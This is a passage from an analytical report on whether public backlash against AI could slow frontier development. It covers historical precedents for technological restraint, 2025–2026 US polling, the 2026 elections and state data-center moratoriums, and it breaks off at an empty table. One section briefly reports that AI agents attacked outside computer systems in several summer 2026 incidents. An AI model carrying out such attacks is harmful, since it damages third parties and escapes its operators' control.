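Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a good check on the table because it needs drilling sites and permits and many Americans opposed it. Drillers pump fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release oil and gas. In a 2016 Gallup poll, 51 percent of Americans opposed fracking and 36 percent favored it. New York banned it. Voters in Denton, Texas, also banned it in November 2014, but within months the state legislature took away cities' power to impose such bans. American oil output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, mostly because of fracking. Many American landowners own the oil and gas beneath their land and receive a share of the revenue. In Britain the state owns these resources, so people living near drilling sites had to put up with noise and tremors but received no royalties. The government has halted fracking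 in England since 2019, except for a few weeks in 2022.

Social media spread despite a poor reputation among its own users. In a 2020 Pew survey, 64 percent of Americans said it had a mostly negative effect on the country, though about seven in ten adults used it. Facebook grew from roughly 2 billion monthly users in 2017 to 3 billion in 2023. Governments eventually imposed some limits, such as Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025, but they did not restrict adults' accounts.

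In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, faced religious objections and warnings from prominent scientists before the first IVF birth in 1978. The US government has never substantially funded IVF research, but clinics sold the treatment privately, and more than 12 million children have been born through it worldwide. In February 2024, Alabama's highest court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. The conservative legislature gave clinics legal protection within three weeks, after the effect on patients in the middle of treatment had made the ruling's harm obvious.

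All three technologies quickly benefited identifiable people who would have noticed losing them. Two others had almost no such people, and governments or scientists held them back without much of a mass movement. The US Senate ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Environmental groups had lobbied against the plane, but its costs were also rising and its engineers had not solved serious technical problems. Regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban stood until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. Few travelers had flown faster than sound, and ordinary jets were cheaper.

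The other example is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected, and an advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. A British team had cancelled a similar test in 2012, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Neither project had customers, and no law stopped them.

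Another bias works in the opposite direction. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms treaties, but they forget technologies that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, makes this point in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), citing examples that include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network. After a government drops a project, observers tend to assume it could never have worked. These forgotten cases are evidence that restraint is more common than it looks. They are weaker evidence about public backlash, since many of the projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or treaty commitments.

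### Earlier searches for a precedent

The researcher Charlie Harrison studied protest directly in 2023. He chose six areas in which a technology had powerful backers or opponents feared large-scale harm: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and GM crops. For each outcome he estimated the influence of protest as

influence = P(restraint with protests) − P(restraint without protests)

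where P is a probability. If a ban had a 50 percent chance with protests and a 20 percent chance without them, the protests added 30 percentage points.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of protest's influence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harvard's geoengineering test cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on GM crop approvals | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Early national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
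| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

These estimates are informed guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He first calculated influence by subtracting the chance of restraint without protests from 100 percent, but changed the definition after a reader pointed out that an event wasn't certain just because it happened. He also looked for cases that combined protest with restraint, so the estimates can't show how often protest fails. They are still useful as a caution, because even a sympathetic researcher thought protest had probably added no more than 30 percentage points to the chance that Germany would close its reactors.

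Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied how large an incentive people had resisted in the cases of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of his studies, emphasizes social norms backed by regulation. It also notes that limits on using a technology can slow its development. Utilities that built fewer reactors, for example, learned less about building them cheaply. Each technology offered society benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but a company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, and much of nuclear power's benefit was cleaner air for the public. AI Impacts considers this the main reason for doubting that anyone resisted a strong temptation. AI companies can charge for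 their product, so they have more to lose from restraint.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used a longer list of examples to argue that restraint is ordinary. She thought people concerned about AI had dismissed a slowdown too quickly, partly because they treated any economic incentive as irresistible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, so even a very valuable technology can go undeveloped for years. Her list of technologies slowed by safety or ethical concerns includes medical research, human cloning and fracking. Fracking is a poor example for the United States, and the list counts technologies that are progressing more slowly than they could, which is hard to measure. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, commented that her proposed ways of slowing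 AI were very different from one another and that some weren't really slowdowns.

Maas has gathered the largest collection, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many of them need much more analysis. Even with a complete list, we couldn't estimate the odds of restraint without also counting the technologies that went ahead.

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI or AI-enabled violence would make people see AI as evil. The stigma would then spread from researchers to investors and suppliers, and could slow AI more than formal regulation could. Landlords might refuse to rent to AI researchers, and banks might drop their companies. Miller offered a psychological mechanism and some analogies, such as the stigma against chemical weapons, but did not test how often stigma stops a profitable industry.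 The backlash arrived within three years, well inside his twenty-year window, but so far it has mainly targeted buildings, and investors have kept paying for them.

### AI on the same conditions

In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, Bauer (1995) offers a reason for the focus on buildings. He compared nuclear power with computing and biotechnology and noted that computers had never provoked mass resistance on the scale that reactors did. A reactor is largely a yes-or-no decision for a community, and it sits in one expensive, visible place. People could choose how much to use a computer, so their objections were spread across many small decisions. His main exception was Germany, where a population census and a computer-readable identity card became major issues in the 1980s, but this fits his explanation because a census is compulsory.

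AI has both features. People can mostly choose whether to use a chatbot, but a data center next door either gets built or doesn't. Communities can therefore fight AI much as they fought reactors. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that a record number of data centers were cancelled in the first quarter of the year amid local resistance.

The industry is also concentrated enough for a national government to regulate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short domestic pause could work partly because most frontier development is in the United States. AI chips come from only a few factories. In these respects AI is more like nuclear power than IVF, which any well-equipped clinic can offer.

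The large number of existing users is less of an obstacle to a limit on training than to a ban on use. More than a billion people use AI, and a ban that cut them off would probably provoke the kind of reaction that Alabama's legislators faced. But under the regime that Barnett describes, people could keep using existing models in place of the ones that companies never trained. They would lose improvements they had not yet seen, much as European shoppers lost GM crops. Users would notice a long halt to data center construction more, because companies also need data centers to serve customers, and a shortage could raise prices or tighten limits on use.

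However, a rival could quickly make the disadvantages of an AI slowdown visible. American farmers could not show European shoppers the GM food they were missing, but anyone with an internet connection could try a better Chinese model on the day of its release. The AI industry would point this out, and it has more money to do so than German utilities or European seed companies had. It also has no equivalent of the food retailers who turned against GM ingredients. Harrison drew a similar contrast between AI and CFCs. DuPont came to support a treaty against CFCs partly because it could sell the replacements, whereas AI companies have no obvious replacement for frontier models.

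The table doesn't show how military value affects whether restrictions last. Countries have given up militarily important technologies. *Paths Untaken* counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden's leaders decided in the 1960s that a small arsenal would add little to the country's security and could draw it into a war. But most of these governments were deciding whether to acquire a weapon that stronger countries already had. An American government that slowed AI would be risking a lead it already held, which would be harder for defense officials to accept.

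How long an AI restriction lasts depends partly on its legal form. Many local pauses are easy to lift, but a zoning change in Peculiar, Missouri, is harder to undo. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how the town's Board of Aldermen voted in October 2024 to remove data centers from the permitted uses of land, which ended a $1.5 billion project. Data centers will stay excluded unless developers persuade the town to change its rules again. State legislatures can still override a town, as Texas did with Denton's fracking ban. If Congress passed a national limit without an expiry date, the Senate's rules and the presidential veto would make it hard to repeal, just as they make such a law hard to pass.

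Two features of AI that aren't in the table make a restriction less likely to hold. A company can move a planned data center much more easily than a utility can move a reactor, which has to be near the customers on its grid. Heninger thinks people exaggerate the danger of whole industries moving abroad, because the clusters of talent and money behind most innovation are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Stem cell research partly supports him, since the best American universities recovered within a few years instead of losing their scientists to other countries. But those scientists could find other funding at home, while a ban on frontier training would leave AI developers no legal way to continue in the country that imposed it.

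AI also changes fast enough to make a rule outdated. The EU applied its GM law to gene editing, but a cap on computing power could fall behind because better methods would let developers build stronger models while staying below it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient chips and training methods as well. Inspectors can easily recognize a reactor under construction, but AI Impacts notes that they may struggle to tell a data center that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine.

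### Whether general-purpose technologies are a separate class

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, rejected most of these comparisons in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He classed AI with electricity, printing and the internal combustion engine as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the economy and makes other inventions possible. He argued that such technologies nearly always spread. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press of its own until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way.

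Harrison replied that general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison for this question. How easily a society can restrain a technology depends on who is driving it and why people want to stop it, and on both counts he found AI more like nuclear power or GM crops. A handful of very large companies build frontier models amid rivalry between states, whereas he traced electricity and the car engine to individual inventors. Opponents of frontier AI often fear a catastrophe, while the Luddites were defending their livelihoods. He added that a technology can be delayed for a long time even if it eventually spreads. Japan's restrictions lasted for generations before they failed, and even a year's delay might matter to someone who thinks AI needs more safety research.

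Harrison's last point is the strongest. The contrast with lone inventors is less convincing, because large companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse soon took over electricity, and governments still didn't stop its spread. Opposition to AI has also changed since he wrote. Many of today's opponents worry about their jobs or electricity bills, which makes them more like the Luddites than he allowed.

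Suleyman's comparison fits the use of AI better than the training of new frontier models. Hospitals, banks and schools already rely on existing models and would resist losing them, as factories would have resisted losing electricity. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need enormous sites and a great deal of power. A government could restrict that training without taking existing models away from their users, though it would still have to consider what similar training was producing in China.

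## What the public thinks about AI and how much it affects votes

The argument that a backlash can force a slowdown assumes that many voters oppose AI and care enough to affect what officials do. American polls from 2025 and 2026 support the first assumption well. The second is harder to judge, because estimates of AI's influence on voters ranged from 1 to 57 percent in surveys taken around the November 2026 election.

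### Worry, regulation and slowing down

People who worry about AI may not want new laws, or may want new laws but not slower development. Pollsters measure these attitudes with different questions, but headlines often merge them.

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Respondents were more positive about its effect on their own lives, which 50 percent called good and 49 percent called bad.

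A few months earlier, only 39 percent of adult citizens expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which covers 1,320 people interviewed between June 16 and July 19. Opinion probably didn't sour by October as much as the gap between the two polls suggests, because Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35 percent did, while almost everyone in the October poll picked a side.

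Support for regulating AI is broader than worry about it. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 29 percent of the sample wanted more regulation without predicting that AI would be bad for the country on balance. They may not want much more, though. In an Ipsos poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 50 percent wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI and 41 percent wanted it to have a minor one.

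*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted September 24–28 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too quickly may want more help for workers or stricter testing rather than a limit on training. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

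In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AI that surpasses humans, polled 2,000 adults on something closer to a policy. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should either be delayed until it was proven safe or never be built. The poll did not specify who would judge the proof or measure how long people would accept a delay.

### Opposition to a data center nearby

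In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one percent were opposed, 48 percent strongly (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In answer to a parallel question, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001, a period that includes the Fukushima accident.

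In Annenberg's first survey, from February and March, only 49 percent of people opposed local data centers. The difference is again largely due to format, because Annenberg offered a neutral answer and about 30 percent of people neither supported nor opposed them. By the summer survey, opposition had risen to 61 percent and support had fallen from 21 to 14 percent. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about its effect on the country, but they opposed a local data center almost as often as people who never used AI (60 and 64 percent).

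Answers also depend on how close the data center would be. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40–40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in their own state and 65 percent in their own town. ABC News found higher national opposition, at about two thirds, but people still objected more to data centers in their own communities. A landslide against a local project therefore overstates support for a national moratorium, and is even weaker evidence of support for limits on frontier AI.

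### How 1 percent and 56 percent can both be right

After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Other coverage said AI had mattered to most voters, including an article the Electronic Privacy Information Center promoted under the headline *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026). The 56 percent figure matches the NBC News exit poll and almost certainly comes from it. In that poll, according to Lundry, 23 percent called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor.

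Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents chose one issue from a list. If so, a voter who cared a great deal about AI but slightly more about prices would not be counted in the 1 percent. NBC's voters could rate any number of issues crucial or major. Ninety percent gave government corruption one of those ratings, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Including AI, the shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues crucial or major.

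| What respondents had to do | Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | AI | 1% |
| Choose the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 3% |
| Choose the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | AI data centers | 3% |
| Rate the issue "crucial" | AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers | About 25% |
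| Say first whether it influenced them at all | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 33% |
| Rate it a crucial or major factor | NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centers | 56% |
| Say how much it influenced them | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 57% "a lot" or "some" |

TrueDot's two larger figures come from an experiment within one OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters. The firm asked a random half of them how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Because the split was random, the wording must account for most of the 24-point gap. Asking "how much" presupposes some influence, and many people go along with that.

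Open questions, which people answer in their own words, tend to produce low numbers for a different reason. Someone who blames a data center for her electricity bill may answer "prices", and the pollster will count her under the cost of living. Forced rankings show more about how people order the issues below first place. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate group America Is All In, made people choose among issues repeatedly. In March AI ranked 30th of 40 issues, but it was rising faster than any other.

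Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers fed the larger anger about prices. But voters can name an issue without changing their vote over it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data center in their community but still voted mainly for Republicans.

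The results for individual candidates point both ways. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent over data centers, and Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt data center approvals, defeated Governor Abbott in Texas. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so the issue may have contributed little to these wins. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the ads did little to set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to run such ads.

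AI probably changed few votes for Congress compared with the cost of living, but it still changed what candidates did. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser at the Newsweek webinar that Mills covered, noted that Abbott and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, both grew more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen either governor's private polls.

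### Whether attacks by AI agents moved opinion

In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked outside computer systems in several incidents. If these incidents caused an opinion shock, attitudes to AI in general should have changed sharply between spring and autumn.

The available polls show at most a small change. A Fox News poll in late January found that 59 percent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, and AP-NORC's September poll found that 64 percent of adults did. Different pollsters sampling different populations can easily disagree by five points. Executives at the leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown shortly before the September poll, so even a real increase might reflect their warnings rather than the attacks.

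Annenberg's surveys are easier to compare because they repeated the same questions. The share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative effect went from 42 percent in the spring to 39 percent in the summer, which is within sampling error, and the share wanting more regulation did not change. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the largest shift on any of the AI questions. Annenberg finished interviewing on July 19, so the surveys don't capture reactions to later events.

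By October, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to ABC News, compared with 65 percent for widespread job losses and 33 percent for human extinction. The attacks may have put hacking at the top of that list, but it could have been there already. A panel survey like the one under way in Germany at the time of Fukushima might have detected an effect that separate polls, months apart, would miss, though even separate polls should have shown a shock as large as the one in Germany.

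### When the question mentions China

President Trump has opposed slowing AI, arguing that it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If this argument persuades voters, polls that mention it should show less support for restraint.

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, asked 3,128 adults to choose between safety and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question did not specify how much slower, and people might have answered differently if slowing down had meant losing the lead in AI.

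Competition with China also ranks fairly low when people rate several goals. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. Americans were also three times as likely to believe China was ahead as to believe the United States was. This belief was wrong, but warnings about losing the lead may be less persuasive to people who think it is already lost.

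The China argument works better against a halt than against consumer protection. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) presented 1,000 registered voters with a case for building data centers that cited China. Voters preferred allowing construction with consumer protections by 44 points, but preferred slowing or stopping construction by only 4. The case also contained other arguments, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of mentioning China.

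Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in 2018, when few Americans had thought much about AI. They gave 2,000 people one of several short texts about competition with China, or no text, and then asked about investing in military AI and cooperating with China. People who read about the dangers of an arms race favored cooperation over investment. Those who supported one policy were hardly more likely to oppose the other, so many respondents did not see the two as alternatives. A text about China can evidently increase support for restraint if it presents the race as the danger. But the experiment was about military AI, and it is too old to show how voters would react to the same texts now.

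### Other democracies and China

Americans are among the most worried about AI of the 25 publics Pew surveyed in 2025. Half of Americans and Italians said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, as did 49 percent of Australians, 45 percent of Canadians and 39 percent of Britons, but only 16 percent of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent. South Korea is a democracy with a large technology industry, so people don't necessarily become anxious about AI because they vote or are exposed to it.

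Pew's survey did not include China, but a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries did. In that survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Even allowing generously for both problems, Chinese leaders seem to face less public pressure to slow AI than American leaders do. That pressure could grow, as it did over GM food in China after a series of food scandals.

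### Who objects, and why

Opposition to local data centers in the United States crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. Gallup found that 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans, and that women were more strongly opposed than men. Young adults are also more opposed than older ones, which is unusual for a new technology. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed local data centers, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older.

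Neither party has gained most voters' trust on AI. In the October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 26 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 19 percent trusted Republicans more, and 49 percent trusted neither. Either party could therefore gain support by taking up the cause of AI's opponents. It also means that voters have not yet learned to judge AI policy by which party supports it, and many might change their minds if the parties divided.

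Electricity bills are the most common explanation for the anger about data centers. When TrueDot asked voters for their main worry about data centers, 23 percent chose higher bills, while AI harms and strain on the grid got 15 percent each. Lundry concludes that data centers lost because they were the part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. FiftyPlusOne describes a poll in which nearly a third of those who supported a local data center changed their minds when the question added a cost to households of $5 a month.

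But when Gallup asked data center opponents in April to explain their opposition in their own words, they mostly cited the environment. Half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About one in five gave economic reasons such as utility bills, and a similar share worried about traffic, land and the quality of local life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports a survey in which people's expectations about local quality of life predicted their support better than any other factor. Bills matter, but cheaper electricity alone would not satisfy many people who live near data centers.

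Objections to AI itself are more varied. In Annenberg's survey, respondents had the worst expectations for privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Distrust of technology companies is also common. Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* reports a Morning Consult poll from December 2025 in which 61 percent said Big Tech had too much influence in Washington. The project campaigns against that influence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Mamo heard a less specific complaint from voters, that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". In TrueDot's poll, more people said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28 percent) than by the facilities themselves (23 percent).

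### Disagreement about the remedy

These groups can all vote against the same data center, but they want different things from the government. A family worried about its power bill might accept a data center that paid for its own electricity. The Rainey Center found that 56 percent of respondents supported, and only 14 percent opposed, a pledge that would make large technology companies build their own power plants. This policy would let AI companies keep adding compute, but it could anger residents who care about pollution, as the power supply for xAI's supercomputers did in Memphis.

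People who fear losing control of AI want rules on the models themselves. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates such rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), found that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept a local data center if safety rules came with it. The institute had an interest in that result, and voters may have agreed to "guardrails" without any particular rule in mind. Still, the result suggests that many opponents would accept data centers in exchange for safety rules, and that such a deal could leave the pace of construction unchanged.

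Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes the same tension among politicians and activists. The construction ban that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, sharing AI's economic gains, and electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about the risk of human extinction when he announced it, while Ocasio-Cortez emphasized more immediate harms. Transformer calls safety advocates "a very junior partner" in the coalition because environmental groups and unions have more members and stronger lobbies. One of Sanders's advisers has accused established safety groups of being too close to the AI companies.

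Safety advocates still gain something from the alliance, since few voters would organize over training rules alone. The risk is that a governor or a member of Congress can satisfy much of the coalition with lower utility bills and stricter zoning, which would barely affect the companies' training plans. Wlezien's thermostat model implies that demand for further restrictions would then weaken before anyone had limited frontier AI.

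## What the AI backlash has restricted and how much it slows AI

By December 2026, American opposition to AI had led to dozens of local bans, a statewide moratorium in New York, and a pause in Texas that regulators had already begun to lift. None of this limited the training of AI models, so the effect on frontier AI depends on how much computing capacity the building restrictions take away and for how long.

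### Maine and New York

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers. In April 2026 its legislators approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts, during which a council would study their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The legislature failed to override the veto. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, so developers there lost money but kept the right to build.

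On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on new permits for data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. State officials will use the time to study environmental effects and draft a requirement that data centers pay more for electricity or supply their own (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*). Legislators had passed a broader moratorium the month before. When Hochul signed the order, large projects totaling more than 12 gigawatts, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state, but developers would probably have abandoned many of them even without the order.

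Similar bills are common, though few have passed. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced or considered moratoriums or similar restrictions, according to Jones Day's *Texas pauses data center approvals for statewide audit stops short of ban* (2026). Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* describes one of the longest proposed moratoriums, a Vermont bill that would freeze construction until July 2030. Labor unions, whose members build data centers, helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June. Unions have much more influence with Democratic legislators than AI companies do, so Democratic control of a state doesn't guarantee a moratorium.

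### The November vote and the Texas pause

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in all but one, according to Fox Business' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). In Granville, Ohio, 82 percent voted for a charter amendment to limit data centers. Each measure binds only one locality, so the elections for governor, especially in Texas, matter more to the national total.

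Governor Greg Abbott began restricting data centers in Texas on August 3, when he ordered an audit of every project waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The queue held more than 1,800 projects and 474 gigawatts, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). Abbott then froze environmental permits for data centers on September 21, according to *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (Enerdata, 2026).

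Texas Governor Abbott's August pause on data center approvals was only partial. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but reported that it did not cover many other projects. The advocacy groups FracTracker and Public Citizen later identified 35 permitting actions that regulators took in the weeks after the order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026).

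Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised something stricter. In July her campaign asked Abbott for an emergency order lasting until the legislature met (*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). The legislature meets in January, about a week before she takes office, so that order would expire before she could issue it. She later pledged an immediate moratorium until legislators pass "real protections", according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). She also wants developers to hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements.

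Her power to do this alone is limited. A Texas governor can press regulators to hold back approvals, but only the legislature can write most of her conditions into law. She will also inherit commissioners whom Abbott appointed to staggered six-year terms. The state's utility regulator expects to ask legislators in January for wider authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, so it may doubt its present powers are enough. Counties can't easily act in the state's place. The head of Angelina County's government told residents, "We have no authority to do a moratorium," according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*.

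Abbott remains governor until January 19. His administration's environmental commission resumed reviewing permits in mid-November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Within days it had approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants that will power data centers on site, according to Thomas's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (2026). One permit lets SpaceX, which now owns xAI, install 35 mobile gas generators. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic are hurrying to get permits before the rules change. Hinojosa could refuse new permits in January, but revoking permits already granted would invite lawsuits. In the short run, her promise of a moratorium may have sped up the projects closest to approval.

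Other new governors are harder to predict. Amy Acton in Ohio supports a moratorium, while Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia campaigned on holding developers accountable. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have already chosen stricter conditions instead of a halt.

### Why Congress is unlikely to impose a halt before 2029

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a national moratorium would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto. He opposes slowing AI, and his term runs until January 2029. A bill would normally also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster.

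Democrats disagree about a data center moratorium. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, supports one (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not taken a position when NOTUS published *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* before the election. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt upgrades as well as new construction, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, so it could stop companies from expanding the sites they already have.

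Two other bills concern the electric grid. The bipartisan GRID Act would bar new data centers that need 20 megawatts or more from connecting to it, though developers could presumably still build with their own gas plants, as several are doing in Texas. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers above 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. Senate Democrats blocked a weaker Republican-backed bill on electricity costs, which their leader, Chuck Schumer, called "toothless". A law on who pays grid costs has better prospects than a ban because members of both parties want credit for lower electricity bills. It would slow construction only if the charges made some projects unprofitable.

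The federal government could also remove restrictions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined independent safety audits with a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. The publication Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but doubted it would pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election.

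The election made a federal override of state AI laws look riskier to support. Democratic groups ran ads against House Republicans over a 2025 vote to weaken those laws, and challengers won seats in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania, according to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026). Even if it passed, an override like the one Obernolte and Trahan drafted would probably leave zoning and power permits alone, since their draft concerned laws on models.

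### Frontier laws that require disclosure

Three states have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. None of the three caps the size of a training run, requires a license or sets a waiting period between models. New York legislators also voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul had that provision removed.

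Complying with these laws takes staff time, which is a small expense for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips. The laws could still slow AI indirectly if an audit or incident report alarmed the public enough to lead to a stronger law. Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models has even less force, because it sets up a voluntary system for government testing.

### How earlier data center halts ended

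Several places stopped building data centers well before the American backlash, mainly because they were running out of power or land.

| Place | Halt | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
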